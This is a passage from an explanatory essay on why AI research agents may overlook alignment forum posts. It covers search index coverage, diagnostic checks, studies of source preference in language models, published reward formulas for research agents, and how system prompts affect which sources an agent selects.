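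When one address fails, the agent can try a crosspost or GreaterWrong, an independent site that displays LessWrong's posts through a lighter interface.

LessWrong also publishes instructions for AI agents to read the site in Markdown, a plain-text format. The instructions list routes for posts, comments, tags, user pages and sequences (ordered series of posts). An agent can request the top comments first, which helps in finding technical objections. It can also send a test request to check whether its own network settings allow it to reach LessWrong.

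A compact version of a post leaves out some mathematics, tables and media, so an agent that reads only that version could miss the definition of goal-directedness it was looking for.

These routes help only if the agent knows about them and its page tool allows them. Some page tools open only addresses that have appeared in a search result or in the user's message. In that case, users can paste the address into their message.

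### Search by title, then by topic, then open the address

Evaluators can tell most of these failures apart with three checks on each missing work. They should run the checks with the agent's own tools, because a post that is easy to find on Google may be missing from the index the agent searches. They should also do this soon after the original run, before the index changes.

The first check is to search for the exact title and the author's name. If nothing comes back, the next searches to try are a distinctive sentence from the post and the titles of any crossposts. Some search tools rewrite queries or match by meaning, so a failed title search is strong evidence, but not proof, that the index lacks the post.

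Next, the evaluator should search for the topic without using the title's words. For the 2021 review, the query might be "how researchers define whether an AI system pursues goals". The evaluator should try several wordings, repeat the queries from the agent's log, and note where the post appears in each list of results.

The last check is to give the post's address to the agent's page tool and compare the result with the page in an ordinary browser. Looking for a sentence from the middle of the post and one of its formulas is a better test than looking for the title, which can appear even when everything else is missing. This check is worth doing even when both searches fail, because the agent may be able to open a post that isn't in the search index if given its address.

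| Title search | Topic search | Page | Likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Opens | The index does not hold the post |
| Finds it | Fails | Opens | The wording of the queries or the ranking of the results |
| Finds it | Finds it | Fails | Page access |
| Finds it | Finds it | Opens | The agent's own queries, or its choice among the results |

In the last case the log settles which cause applies, because it shows whether the agent's queries returned the post.

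The same checks should be run on preprints for comparison. Suppose a title search finds four of the ten missing forum posts in the earlier example and all three of the missing preprints. The index then holds 19 of the 25 posts (76%), and the agent's queries returned 15 of those 19 (79%). The index holds all of the preprints, and the queries returned 88% of them. The forum posts' disadvantage at the first stage, a ratio of 0.68, is therefore the product of 0.76 for index coverage and 0.90 for wording and ranking. Better queries could recover at most four of the missing posts, because the other six are not in the index and need a different index or a direct address.

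Suppose also that the log shows requests for two of the three unopened posts, both of which returned only a JavaScript notice, and no request for the third. Then, of the 13 posts lost before the agent read them, six were missing from the index, four were missed because of wording or ranking, two would not load, and the agent passed over one. At most one of the 13 losses could therefore come from the agent's choice among the results. The ranking may favour popular sites, but that bias would come from the search engine, not the agent. These checks cannot explain why the agent left six other posts out of its report after opening them.

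## Testing whether the place of publication changes what the agent selects

An agent that opens twelve forum posts and uses six may have found the other six less relevant, or it may have rated them lower because of where they appeared. Researchers can test this by comparing works from different sites that meet a request equally well, or by keeping a text fixed and changing its web address. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues at Seoul National University did both with 12 language models. Their scholarly results cover arXiv, several blog hosts and one large forum, although they did not study alignment writing specifically.

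### Matched results in rotated lists

The scholarly part of the study used 2,536 requests from ScholarGym, a collection of literature-search questions. One example request in the study's prompts is for papers that proposed ways to create extra training text, such as replacing words with synonyms. For each request, the agent wrote a query and received up to ten results from Tavily, a commercial search service. The agent could select any number of results or search again, but it could not open any page, so it had to choose using only titles, snippets and web addresses.

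Song and colleagues then needed pairs of equally suitable results. They had a language model break each request into checkable requirements, and people reviewed the list. A language model then judged which requirements each result met, using only the title and snippet with site names removed. Two people judged a sample of 100 scholarly results for comparison. The model agreed with them on 85% of the requirements, as often as they agreed with each other.

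Two results from the same list formed a matched pair if they came from different sites and met exactly the same requirements. Depending on the model, this gave about 35,000 to 51,000 scholarly pairs.

The researchers rotated every list of results to cancel out the effect of order. For a list of nine, they ran the agent nine times, moving each result down one place between runs and returning the last to the top. This let them compare an arXiv paper in third place in one run with a Medium post in third place in another. They scored the comparison +1 if the agent selected only the arXiv paper, −1 if it selected only the Medium post, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

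### From choices to a preference score

Averaging these outcomes for each site would be misleading, because a site looks strong if its results mostly appear beside ones that the agent rarely selects. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. It gives each site a rating, β, that takes the strength of its opponents into account. Their version also allows for ties. For results from sites i and j, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in these proportions:

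| Outcome | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| The agent selects only the result from site i | e^(βᵢ) |
| The agent selects only the result from site j | e^(βⱼ) |
| The agent selects both or neither | νe^((βᵢ + βⱼ)/2) |

A larger ν means more ties. The researchers set the average site's rating to zero and converted every other rating into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

The score, τ, is the probability that the agent selects only this site's result minus the probability that it selects only the average site's result. For example, if β = 0.8 for a site and ν = 1, then e^0.8 is about 2.23 and e^0.4 about 1.49, so τ = 1.23/4.72, or 0.26. The agent would select only this site's result 47% of the time and only the average site's result 21% of the time, and the other 32% would be ties.

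If ν were 4, the same rating would give only 13 points, because ties would be much more common. Two models can therefore have different scores for arXiv partly because one more often selects both results or neither. The scores are safer for comparing sites within one model than for ranking models by bias.

The researchers resampled whole requests 10,000 times to estimate how much each rating could vary by chance. They called a site preferred or dispreferred only if the evidence was still clear after they corrected for testing hundreds of sites. They called the rest neutral, which can mean that there were too few comparisons to tell.

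A single rating per site is also a simplification. Across pairs of scholarly sites, the correlation between the model's predictions and the agents' choices ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, but agents may also choose a site more often when it is paired with certain other sites than we would expect from its rating.

### Scores for preprints, blogs and a forum

The scores below are in percentage points and give the lowest and highest values among the 12 models.

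| Site | What it mostly holds | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Conference papers on language processing | +16 to +47 |
| PMLR | Proceedings of machine-learning conferences | +16 to +46 |
| arXiv | Preprints and copies of published papers | +16 to +34 |
| OpenReview | Conference submissions and their reviews | +1 to +29 |
| Springer | Journals and academic books | +6 to +25 |
| ScienceDirect | Journals and academic books | −1 to +18 |
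| GitHub Pages | Personal sites, blogs and project pages | +8 to +17 |
| Medium | Blog posts that anyone can publish | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | Forum discussions | −38 to −21 |

Judging by these figures, the agents probably do not strictly prefer peer-reviewed work. With all 12 models, arXiv scored higher than ScienceDirect and Springer, which mostly publish refereed papers. However, arXiv's score mixes true preprints with copies of conference papers. PMLR, which publishes refereed proceedings, scored higher than arXiv with seven models, the same with three and lower with two. Agents may slightly favour conference proceedings, but they will probably not pass over a paper because it is on arXiv.

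GitHub Pages had a positive score with every model and Medium had a negative one, so the agents didn't avoid all blogs. The two sites also differ in content. Researchers often use GitHub Pages for a project page that presents a paper and its results, while many Medium articles explain other people's work to beginners. The scores therefore don't show how much better the same careful alignment essay would do on GitHub Pages than on Medium.

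Popularity doesn't explain the ranking either, since all 12 models had negative scores for both Reddit and YouTube. Amani and colleagues did find a tilt towards popular sites, but that was in everyday conversations, where a Reddit thread may be what the user wants.

The models sometimes differed on individual researchers' sites, so a result for one model can be wrong for another. Eugeneyan.com, a personal site about machine learning, scored +21 with Llama-4-Scout but −37 with GPT-5.4-nano and −30 with GPT-5.6-Luna. The other nine models showed no clear preference. Aman.ai, another personal site, scored +21 with Tulu-3-8B and −31 with GPT-5.4-nano, and the other ten models were neutral. Song and colleagues list these sites because the models differed on them, so the sites are not a fair sample of personal blogs.

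### The requests asked for papers

Some of the apparent bias against Medium and Reddit may come from agents doing what users asked. In their instructions for extracting requirements, the researchers assume that every correct answer is a paper and tell the model never to list "is a paper" as a requirement. But the search also returned blog posts and forum threads. A Medium article that explains a method in detail could therefore match the original paper on every listed requirement. An agent that chose the paper because the user wanted a paper would be right, but its choice would be counted as evidence of a source preference.

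The judging instructions reduce this problem, because a result that mentions a method only as earlier work gets no credit if the user wanted a work that proposes or uses it. But the judge saw only a title and a snippet, and a snippet of an explanatory article can read much like an abstract.

In alignment research, a forum post may be one of the best answers to a question such as how researchers have defined goal-directedness. An agent that passes over the post because it is not a paper has made a mistake, unless the user asked for papers. The ScholarGym results cannot show how agents would treat posts when users want useful work in any format.

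### When a less suitable result wins

Song and colleagues also looked at unequal pairs, in which one result met one more requirement than the other. They counted how often the agent selected only the less suitable result, as a share of the comparisons in which it selected exactly one of the two. The scholarly figures for the 12 models were:

| Site of the less suitable result | Site of the better result | How often the less suitable result won |
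|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 48–70% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 9–31% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 1–9% |

Eleven of the 12 models chose a less suitable result from a preferred site more than half the time when the alternative was a better result from a dispreferred site. If the site made no difference, the top and bottom rows would be about the same.

These percentages exclude every comparison in which the agent took both results or neither, so they do not mean that agents reject most good results from dispreferred sites. As before, when the request is for a paper, the supposedly better result could be a Reddit thread that covers three parts of the request, competing with an actual paper that covers two. The researchers also used the same runs to decide which sites were preferred, so some of the contrast may come from chance patterns in those runs.

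Agents seem to have avoided dispreferred sites slightly more strongly than they favored preferred ones. They chose a less suitable result from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site 21–45% of the time. They chose a less suitable result from a neutral site over a better one from a dispreferred site 26–48% of the time, and this second rate was higher for 11 of the 12 models. Copying an essay from a dispreferred site to a neutral one might therefore help it a good deal, even if arXiv would not accept it.

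### The same text under another address

A paper and a post matched on requirements can still differ in other ways, such as how clear the title is or how much evidence the snippet gives. Song and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed only the information about the site in the results.

Researchers replayed earlier searches with 11 of the models, first removing web addresses and replacing site names in the text with "the website". Restoring both raised the scores of sites the models preferred by an average of 5.8 points across scholarly, shopping and hotel searches, and lowered those of disfavored sites by 5.9 points. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change from restoring both. Agents can therefore treat a result differently because of its address, even if the text doesn't say it was "posted on Reddit".

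In the other experiment, the researchers matched each result from a preferred site with one from a dispreferred site. They hid site names in the text and asked the agent to choose one result from each pair. They showed each pair with its original addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. Each text therefore appeared under both addresses and in both positions, so any difference in quality between the two texts balanced out.

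In the scholarly searches, the 12 models chose the preferred address 54.4% to 60.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the address had no effect. The difference was statistically significant for every model, with 877 to 1,979 pairs per model.

This is much better evidence of a source preference than the scores from ordinary searches. It also suggests that the effect is limited, because even with Llama-4-Maverick, the most strongly affected model, the agent chose the dispreferred address 39% of the time. In ordinary searches, arXiv's and Reddit's scores were at least 38 points apart with every model. The tests measure different kinds of choice, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but differences in the texts probably account for much of the gap in ordinary searches.

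Some of the shift may be a sensible guess about what each page contains. The agent saw a short snippet but could not open the page to check, and a user who wants a paper is more likely to find one at arXiv.org than at Reddit.com. The experiment also showed only each site's main address, such as https://arxiv.org/, instead of the page's full address. In normal use, an agent would see an arXiv number or a post's title in the address, and might react more or less strongly.

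### No score for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum

Neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum appears in any of the study's tables, including those in the appendices. The scholarly tables give scores only for the 20 most frequent sites and for sites on which models disagreed. Each model had ratings for between 308 and 443 scholarly sites, so LessWrong may have a rating that the researchers did not publish. They plan to release their data, which would show whether it does. Reddit is a poor substitute because its discussions cover all kinds of subjects and relatively few present original research.

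The method rates whole domains, so even a LessWrong score would not distinguish a technical post with an experiment from a short opinion piece. Most small alignment blogs would have no score of their own, because the researchers pooled all sites with fewer than 15 matched pairs into one group.

The agents in this study also had less information than a research agent usually does, because they chose from snippets. The results therefore apply best to the stage at which an agent decides what to open. An agent that has read 5,000 words of an essay may have less reason to rely on its web address. Song and colleagues' shopping experiments give this some support, since adding a missing price to both products made the site matter less. But those experiments don't show how an agent would weigh an essay it has read in full.

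Many of the 12 models are small or inexpensive, and none is a Claude model. More capable models would not necessarily have weaker preferences. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, averaged over the most frequent sites in the three kinds of search.

### Journal names on the same research

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a journal's or conference's name more directly. The researchers had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of the title and abstract of each recent preprint in their sample. They gave the two versions different publication venues and asked a language model which paper belonged on the reading list for a university seminar. Both versions described the same research, so a model with no preference among venues would choose each about half the time, after averaging over the effects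 of order and wording.

The effect depended strongly on whether the place of publication fit the paper's subject. In one result the researchers highlight, models chose the version attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer-vision papers. They also favoured a leading language-processing conference for papers in that field and a computer-vision conference for papers on vision.

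Results from general scholarly searches may not predict how agents treat alignment forums, because a model may associate the Alignment Forum with alignment as closely as it associates a medical journal with medicine. If so, the Forum's address could make an agent more likely to select a post on goal-directedness, even if it would make the agent less likely to select one on computer vision. Khan and colleagues did not test this. They used 50 highly ranked journals and conferences, and no preprint servers, forums or blogs.

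When the researchers replaced the venue's name with its h5-index, models consistently favoured the higher number. (A venue has an h5-index of 100 if 100 of its articles from the past five years have at least 100 citations each.) Forum posts have no equivalent, and votes on LessWrong are hard to compare with citations. An agent that relies on such numbers could therefore favour papers even if a forum's name had no effect on its choices.

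How a source is identified can also affect a model's choice. In a test with news outlets, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% of the time when given its X account name, "@apfactcheck". A model might similarly react to the words "Alignment Forum" but not to the address of a mirror site that carries the same post.

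Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show which ones it will select. Khan and colleagues also had models compare venues directly, without any papers attached. For nine of the 12 models, preferences varied more from venue to venue in the direct comparisons than when the models chose between papers. With GPT-4.1-Mini, the standard deviation of the venues' selection rates was 29.5 points in the direct comparisons and 13.7 points in the choices between papers. An agent that calls LessWrong unreliable when asked might still use its posts often.

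The 12 models in this study were also small, but the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences. Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to learn such preferences from their training data, but they did not test where the preferences came from.

### Institutions and individuals

A laboratory post has an organisation behind it, while a personal blog post usually has only its author. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied a similar contrast using invented government agencies, newspapers, people and social media users as sources, so that no model could know their reputations.

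Each test presented two tables about a fictional person, place, product or other subject. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. A model had to choose one answer, first without knowing the sources and then with a source attached to each table. The researchers measured how the sources changed the probability of an answer:

Source preference = P(answer A with sources shown) − P(answer A without sources)

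If a model gave answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a government agency supported A and a social media user supported B, its preference for the agency would be 12 percentage points. The researchers repeated the tests with the tables in the opposite order to control for position.

Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers as sources to individual people and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. All 13 models preferred information with any named source to information without one. Models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, but an academic title before a person's name made only a small difference.

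These results fit the idea that agents respond to institutional standing, but the tests differ considerably from writing a research report. The models chose between bare facts in tables, without reasoning step by step, and could not look for more evidence. An agent writing a report can examine the argument in an alignment essay and cite both sides of a disagreement. It is also unclear whether a model would treat an Alignment Forum post as coming from the Forum or from its individual author.

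Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse the ranking. When they showed the same table twice, both times from the same social media user, every model favoured that user's answer over the government agency's. The average shift was about 30 points, compared with about 6 when they named two different users above a single table, so repeating the text had more effect than naming a second user.

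An agent that retrieves copies of the same post from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong may give the post's argument more weight than one it finds in a single paper. This might partly offset any disadvantage the post has because of its web address. But the repetition is a poor reason to trust the post, since the extra copies add no new evidence.

### One alignment text at several addresses

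None of these three studies compares alignment posts with alignment preprints, but an evaluator can adapt their methods. The basic test is to show an agent the same alignment text in separate runs as an arXiv page, an Alignment Forum post and an essay on a researcher's personal site. If the agent uses the text more often when it appears on one site, the quality of the argument cannot explain the difference.

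The test needs texts that could plausibly appear as a blog post, a forum post or a preprint, such as a short proposal for measuring goal-directedness with a small experiment. The evaluator should remove votes, comments, crosspost notices and any mention of a site from the text, and keep the author and date the same across versions. An arXiv address contains the year and month of submission, so the invented address has to match the date.

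Famous posts are a bad choice for this test because the model may recognise them. It may associate Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, for example, with the site where it first appeared, whatever address the evaluator shows. The evaluator can instead paraphrase recent work, as Khan and colleagues did. It also helps to ask the model in a separate conversation who wrote each text, and to drop any text whose author it identifies.

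The evaluator should test style separately, because an agent might favour text that looks like a paper wherever it appears. The evaluator can prepare two versions of each text with the same claims and evidence, one with an abstract and formal headings and the other written as a forum post, and present each version under all three addresses. The agent is responding to style if it selects the formal version more often at every address, and to the address if it selects both versions more often under the arXiv address.

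The other results in the list should stay the same while the test item takes each position in turn. Each list should contain only one copy of the text, because several copies could trigger the repetition effect. With 60 texts, three addresses and eight list positions, this takes 1,440 runs for each style of writing.

The request should state that posts and essays are acceptable. A second set of runs can ask for peer-reviewed papers only, in which case the agent should reject the Forum post and the personal essay. An agent that favours arXiv under both requests has a source preference that the user did not ask for. If it favours arXiv only when the user asks for papers, it may just be following the request.

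Evaluators should record separately whether the agent opens the text and whether it uses the text in its report. To measure whether the address affects the agent's use of a text it has already read, they can start a run with the full text open. The page tool must return the same text for every address and must not access the live web, where the agent would discover that the invented page does not exist.

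Adding LessWrong and Redwood Research's blog, which probably has fewer readers than LessWrong, would help to separate the effect of institutional standing from that of popularity. An agent should select the same text more often from Redwood's blog if it responds to institutional standing, and more often from LessWrong if it responds to popularity.

The number of texts matters more than the number of repeated runs, because the address may affect selection much more for some texts than for others. Suppose the arXiv address raises selection by an average of 12 points over the Alignment Forum address, with a standard deviation of 30 points across texts. With 20 texts, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 26 points, so the evaluator could not rule out that the address has no effect. With 60 texts, it would run from about 4 to 20 points.

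An effect of this size would explain only part of the losses in the earlier invented example, where the agent used 50% of the forum posts it opened and 73% of the preprints, a gap of 23 percentage points. If an arXiv address raised the use of opened posts by 12 points, the agent would use one or two more of the 12 posts. It would still leave out four or five, and the evaluator would have to look for the reason in their relevance, style or strength of argument.

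## Finding out whether training or instructions cause the preference

When an agent uses a text more often under an arXiv address than under an Alignment Forum address, a popular explanation is that AI companies train their agents to favour authority. The preference could also come from the instructions that developers give the agent, or be a by-product of training that never scored sources.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are worked examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. This training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. After training, developers can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before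 the user's question.

The claim about authority is easiest to check for reinforcement learning, because some research groups publish the exact formula for their reward.

### What three published rewards score

In January 2026, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, introduced Citation-aware Rubric Rewards. Their training questions are like puzzles, with several unnamed people, places or things that the agent has to identify on the way to a short answer. A language model first splits each question into single factual statements. A statement counts if the agent's response names everything the statement refers to, the pages it cites support the statement, and other supported statements link it to the final answer. The reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks:

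rubric reward = statements that pass / all statements

An agent receives the rubric reward only if its final answer is correct. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 0.7, and the rubric reward, scaled against the best attempt at the same question, added at most 0.3. The formula has no term for who published a page, so a forum comment that supports a statement counts as much as a journal article that supports it.

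The other two rewards are for agents that write full reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, published theirs in June, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, followed in September. Both give each finished report a weighted total:

| Part of the reward | DeepRubric | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the report's content | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Citations | 0.20 | 0.15 |
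| Format | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Number of searches and page visits | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Length | none | 0.05 |

If either reward favoured prestigious sources directly, the citation part would be the natural place for it. DeepRubric calculates that part as follows:

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F₁ + 0.4 × citation format

F₁ = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Recall here measures how well the cited text supports one claim. A language model judge gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim with partial support from a relevant page therefore scores (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, whether the page is a NeurIPS paper or a LessWrong post. A factual claim that needs a citation and has none scores 0.

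The format score depends partly on whether each citation refers to a text the agent retrieved and whether citations are spread through the report. It also rises with the number of distinct sources, but only up to six, and this adds at most 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.6%, of the total reward. An agent that has found six sources therefore gains almost nothing from finding a seventh, unless the new source helps it meet one of the content criteria. This gives the agent little incentive to do the complete search that a reference list of 50 works is meant to test.

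Dr.Credit also scores citations by whether they refer to retrieved pages and support the claims. It instructs the judge not to consider "source authority", so the popular explanation that training rewards citing authoritative sources is wrong for the citation part of this reward.

### Criteria that come from papers

The content criteria carry far more weight than citations, and they could favour papers without scoring sources. Zhu, Wei and colleagues generated their criteria from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific literature, and a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A language model broke each topic into smaller questions, found documents in the collections that answered them, and turned the answers into criteria. It then wrote a research question to match. This produced 9,064 research questions with criteria.

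During reinforcement learning, the agent's search tools covered only an encyclopedia and scientific papers, so it had little or no opportunity to learn when a forum post is worth opening.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues reused the questions and criteria, but their agent searched the live web through Google, so it could open forum posts. It could earn credit for using a post only if the post contained something that Wikipedia or the scientific literature had already suggested as a criterion. If a training question had been about definitions of goal-directedness, the agent could have earned credit for a definition from a published paper, but one that appeared only in the 2021 Forum review would have taken up space in the report for no reward.

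An agent trained this way could learn that papers lead to higher rewards than posts, even though every judge followed its instructions and ignored authority. It is uncertain whether agents do learn this, because the two teams measured the quality of the reports, not how the agents' choice of sites changed during training.

The search tool further limits what the agent sees. In Dr.Credit, each query returns at most three results. If the 2021 review came fourth, as in the earlier example run, the agent would not see it.

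### Where authority does enter Dr.Credit

Before reinforcement learning, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained their model on 1,505 demonstrations by a larger model, GLM-5.2. They had prompted GLM-5.2 to gather enough "authoritative evidence" to cover the question. Before training the smaller model, they replaced that prompt in the demonstrations with a plainer one that doesn't mention authority.

The smaller model therefore learned to imitate research that GLM-5.2 had done under a request for authority, which the smaller model never saw. If the phrase made GLM-5.2 choose journals over blogs, the smaller model may have learned to do so by default. But the phrase may have had no effect. Finding out would require a second set of demonstrations, made with a prompt without the phrase.

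A source's authority can also affect the scores for individual page visits. Dr.Credit's main innovation is to give credit during the research as well as for the final report. After each visit, a judge compares the new page with the evidence the agent has already found for each criterion. A visit that adds nothing to a criterion earns 0, a partial clue earns 0.2 and strong new evidence earns 0.5. Repeating known information earns nothing, but the judge may give credit for "a materially stronger source". Under the instructions, evidence that covers only a secondary part of a criterion can't earn the top score just because it is authoritative.

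Suppose the agent finds a definition in a Forum post, then the same definition in a conference paper. Opening the paper can earn 0.2 or more if the judge considers it a stronger source. If the agent reads the paper first, the post will probably earn nothing, because its content is no longer new. So the agent has a reason to look for a paper that confirms a post, but little reason to trace a paper's idea back to the post that introduced it. However, the instructions don't define "stronger", so a judge could consider the original post the stronger source when the question is who proposed the idea.

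The visit scores also seem to make agents open fewer pages. In an analysis of held-out questions, the team scored 365 visits by the Dr.Credit agent and 668 by an agent with the same data and final-report reward but no credit for individual steps. Opening fewer pages is efficient for covering the criteria, but it leaves fewer chances to reach the original post when someone is tracing the history of an idea.

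### Benchmarks and citation counts

Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of an agent to keep, so a benchmark that favoured highly cited works could have a similar effect to a training reward, even though it doesn't train the agent directly.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) evaluates systems that find sources and synthesise research. One of its seven measures is document importance. A measure like this would penalise forum posts if it defined importance by citation counts, so evaluators should check the definition before treating a low score as evidence of poor retrieval.

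Suppose a benchmark scores a report's importance by the median citation count of the works it cites. An agent cites five papers with 40, 60, 80, 120 and 300 citations, so the median is 80. It then improves the report by adding four relevant forum posts, which have 0, 0, 1 and 2 formal citations. The median falls to 40, so the report's importance score halves even though the report is better.

*DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, reports an "effective citation count". This appears to count the useful citations an agent makes, not the number of times other authors have cited a work, which is what "citation count" usually means. If so, a forum post that supports a claim would count as much as a famous paper.

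### How a preference can form without a reward for it

Song and colleagues showed in *Source Preference in the Wild* that a model can learn to prefer a source even if the training never scores sources. They used pairs of products in which one met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. They removed the real retailers' names and assigned each product to an invented retailer, such as Kelto or Varnis.

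The researchers trained three small models with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model two responses and makes the better one more likely. The better response was always the one that selected the better product, regardless of the retailer's name. The researchers varied how often each name accompanied the better product. Kelto had the better product in half of the pairs in one version of the training data, 80% in another and 20% in a third.

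They then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements. As in their address-swapping experiment, they alternated the names and positions, so a rate near 50% means no preference. They repeated the experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress:

| How often the target retailer had the better product in training | Later choice of an invented target | Later choice of Amazon |
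|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

In the 80% version, a model could get four out of five training pairs right by looking only at the name. The model learns this shortcut because it works well enough, and keeps using it when the name no longer gives any information about the products.

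The Amazon results also suggest a remedy. All three models initially favoured Amazon, and training on balanced pairs almost eliminated the preference. Developers of a research agent could try training it on questions whose best answer is in a post as often as in a paper.

Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning. Dr.Credit's agent attempts each question eight times, and the reward for a final report applies to every step that led to it. If the attempts that relied on arXiv usually score higher because papers contain more of the required facts, training will reinforce the choice of arXiv. However, Song and colleagues used a different training method and tested a single choice between two products, so their percentages don't show how large the effect would be in an agent that writes reports.

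Song and colleagues also looked for signs that existing preferences arose in this way. Among each model's 20 most frequent scholarly sites, those whose results met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.49 for the top ten sites and 0.71 for the top 30. This pattern is consistent with models having learned which sites usually have good answers, but the researchers state that it doesn't establish what the training data contained or why the preferences arose. The better sites might also differ in ways that the matching missed.

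If the explanation is right, the preference may be a reasonable generalisation that fails in alignment theory. For most scientific questions, arXiv is probably a better place to look than a discussion forum. But much of alignment theory first appeared on the Alignment Forum, so an agent that applies the same rule to it will do badly.

One of the three models in the Amazon experiment was Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Tulu from before its developers applied preference training or reinforcement learning. It already chose Amazon over the three other retailers 58.0% to 62.7% of the time, so its preference must have come from pretraining or demonstrations. This shows that a source preference can form without a reward, though the evidence comes from a small model choosing products.

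### Instructions that help blogs and instructions that hurt them

An agent can also favour authority without being instructed to. In Song and colleagues' ordinary searches, all 12 models received the same system prompt, which asked them to read the titles, addresses and snippets and select results worth presenting to the user. The prompt didn't say which kinds of source to trust, yet the models favoured arXiv and avoided Reddit. Telling them to read the addresses may have made the effect somewhat stronger.

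Commercial products usually have longer prompts, which can change an agent's choices in either direction. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that divides a question among several subagents, which search in parallel. People testing early versions noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms (sites that publish large amounts of text designed to rank well in search engines) over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

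Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts and reports that this helped, but gives no figures. An instruction to prefer "authoritative" sources would have favored personal blogs here, because Anthropic counts good ones as authoritative. So a company that tells its agent to use authoritative sources isn't necessarily telling it to avoid blogs.

Anthropic also used a language model to grade the system's reports on criteria including accuracy, completeness and source quality. The source quality grade depended on whether the agent had used primary sources instead of lower-quality secondary ones. A Forum post that introduced a definition is a primary source for that definition, so citing it should earn a good score if the grading model identifies the post as the origin. Anthropic describes the grading as a way to evaluate the system and doesn't say that the scores served as a reward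 in training.

Instructions that never mention sources can also affect whether an agent finds posts. Anthropic's prompts advised agents to prefer specialised tools over generic ones. This is sensible in general, but an agent with both a web search and an academic search tool might use only the academic one for a question about alignment. If the academic index holds no forum posts, the agent will miss them all.

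Anthropic also published some example prompts from the system, as the software developer and blogger Willison pointed out. The prompt for subagents lists signs of a problematic source, such as marketing language, false authority and speculation about the future. It includes an instruction to report speculation as speculation, not as established fact. Conceptual alignment essays discuss systems that don't exist yet and often use words like "could" and "may". A careful subagent would pass on such an essay's argument and note that it is speculative, but a less careful one might treat the wording as a sign of poor quality and leave the essay out.

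Other instructions explicitly favor other sources over blogs. 21st.dev's *Deep researcher*, a ready-made prompt for a research agent, tells the agent to "prefer primary sources, official docs, peer-reviewed work over blog posts and aggregators". This instruction can contradict itself in alignment research. For example, Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research is both a primary source for his argument and a post on a personal site. The agent has to decide which part of the rule applies, and it could reasonably decide differently on different runs.

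This template shows that such instructions exist, but not how common they are or whether any large company uses one. An agent built on it could neglect blogs even if the underlying model had no preference. Evaluators should read the system prompt, if they have access to it, before attributing the neglect to the model.

### Which prompt changes worked

Song and colleagues' shopping experiments suggest that telling an agent to ignore where a work appeared may not reduce its source preference.

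The researchers had noticed that agents sometimes used a retailer's reputation to fill in missing information. In one example, the user wanted a product for under $50 and neither description gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart product because Walmart's prices are typically low. The researchers tried three changes with five models: adding the same suitable price to both descriptions, adding an instruction that the retailer's address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and adding an instruction that the less favoured retailer is usually cheap.

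The figures below show how often each model chose the favoured retailer's product, first without any change and then with each change on its own.

| Model | No change | Same price added | "No relation" | "Usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
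| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models that the address was irrelevant to price made almost no difference. Giving them a positive expectation about the other retailer reduced the preference in every model, although all five still chose the favoured retailer more than half the time. Some of the remaining preference may reflect real differences between the products, since this experiment did not swap the retailers' names.

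Adding the missing price also helped every model, and it helped Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B more than either instruction did. In principle it is also the most attractive remedy, because it gives the agent better information instead of a new prejudice. The "usually cheap" instruction could be false, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it only counteracts the preference and requires someone to know which source the model disfavours.

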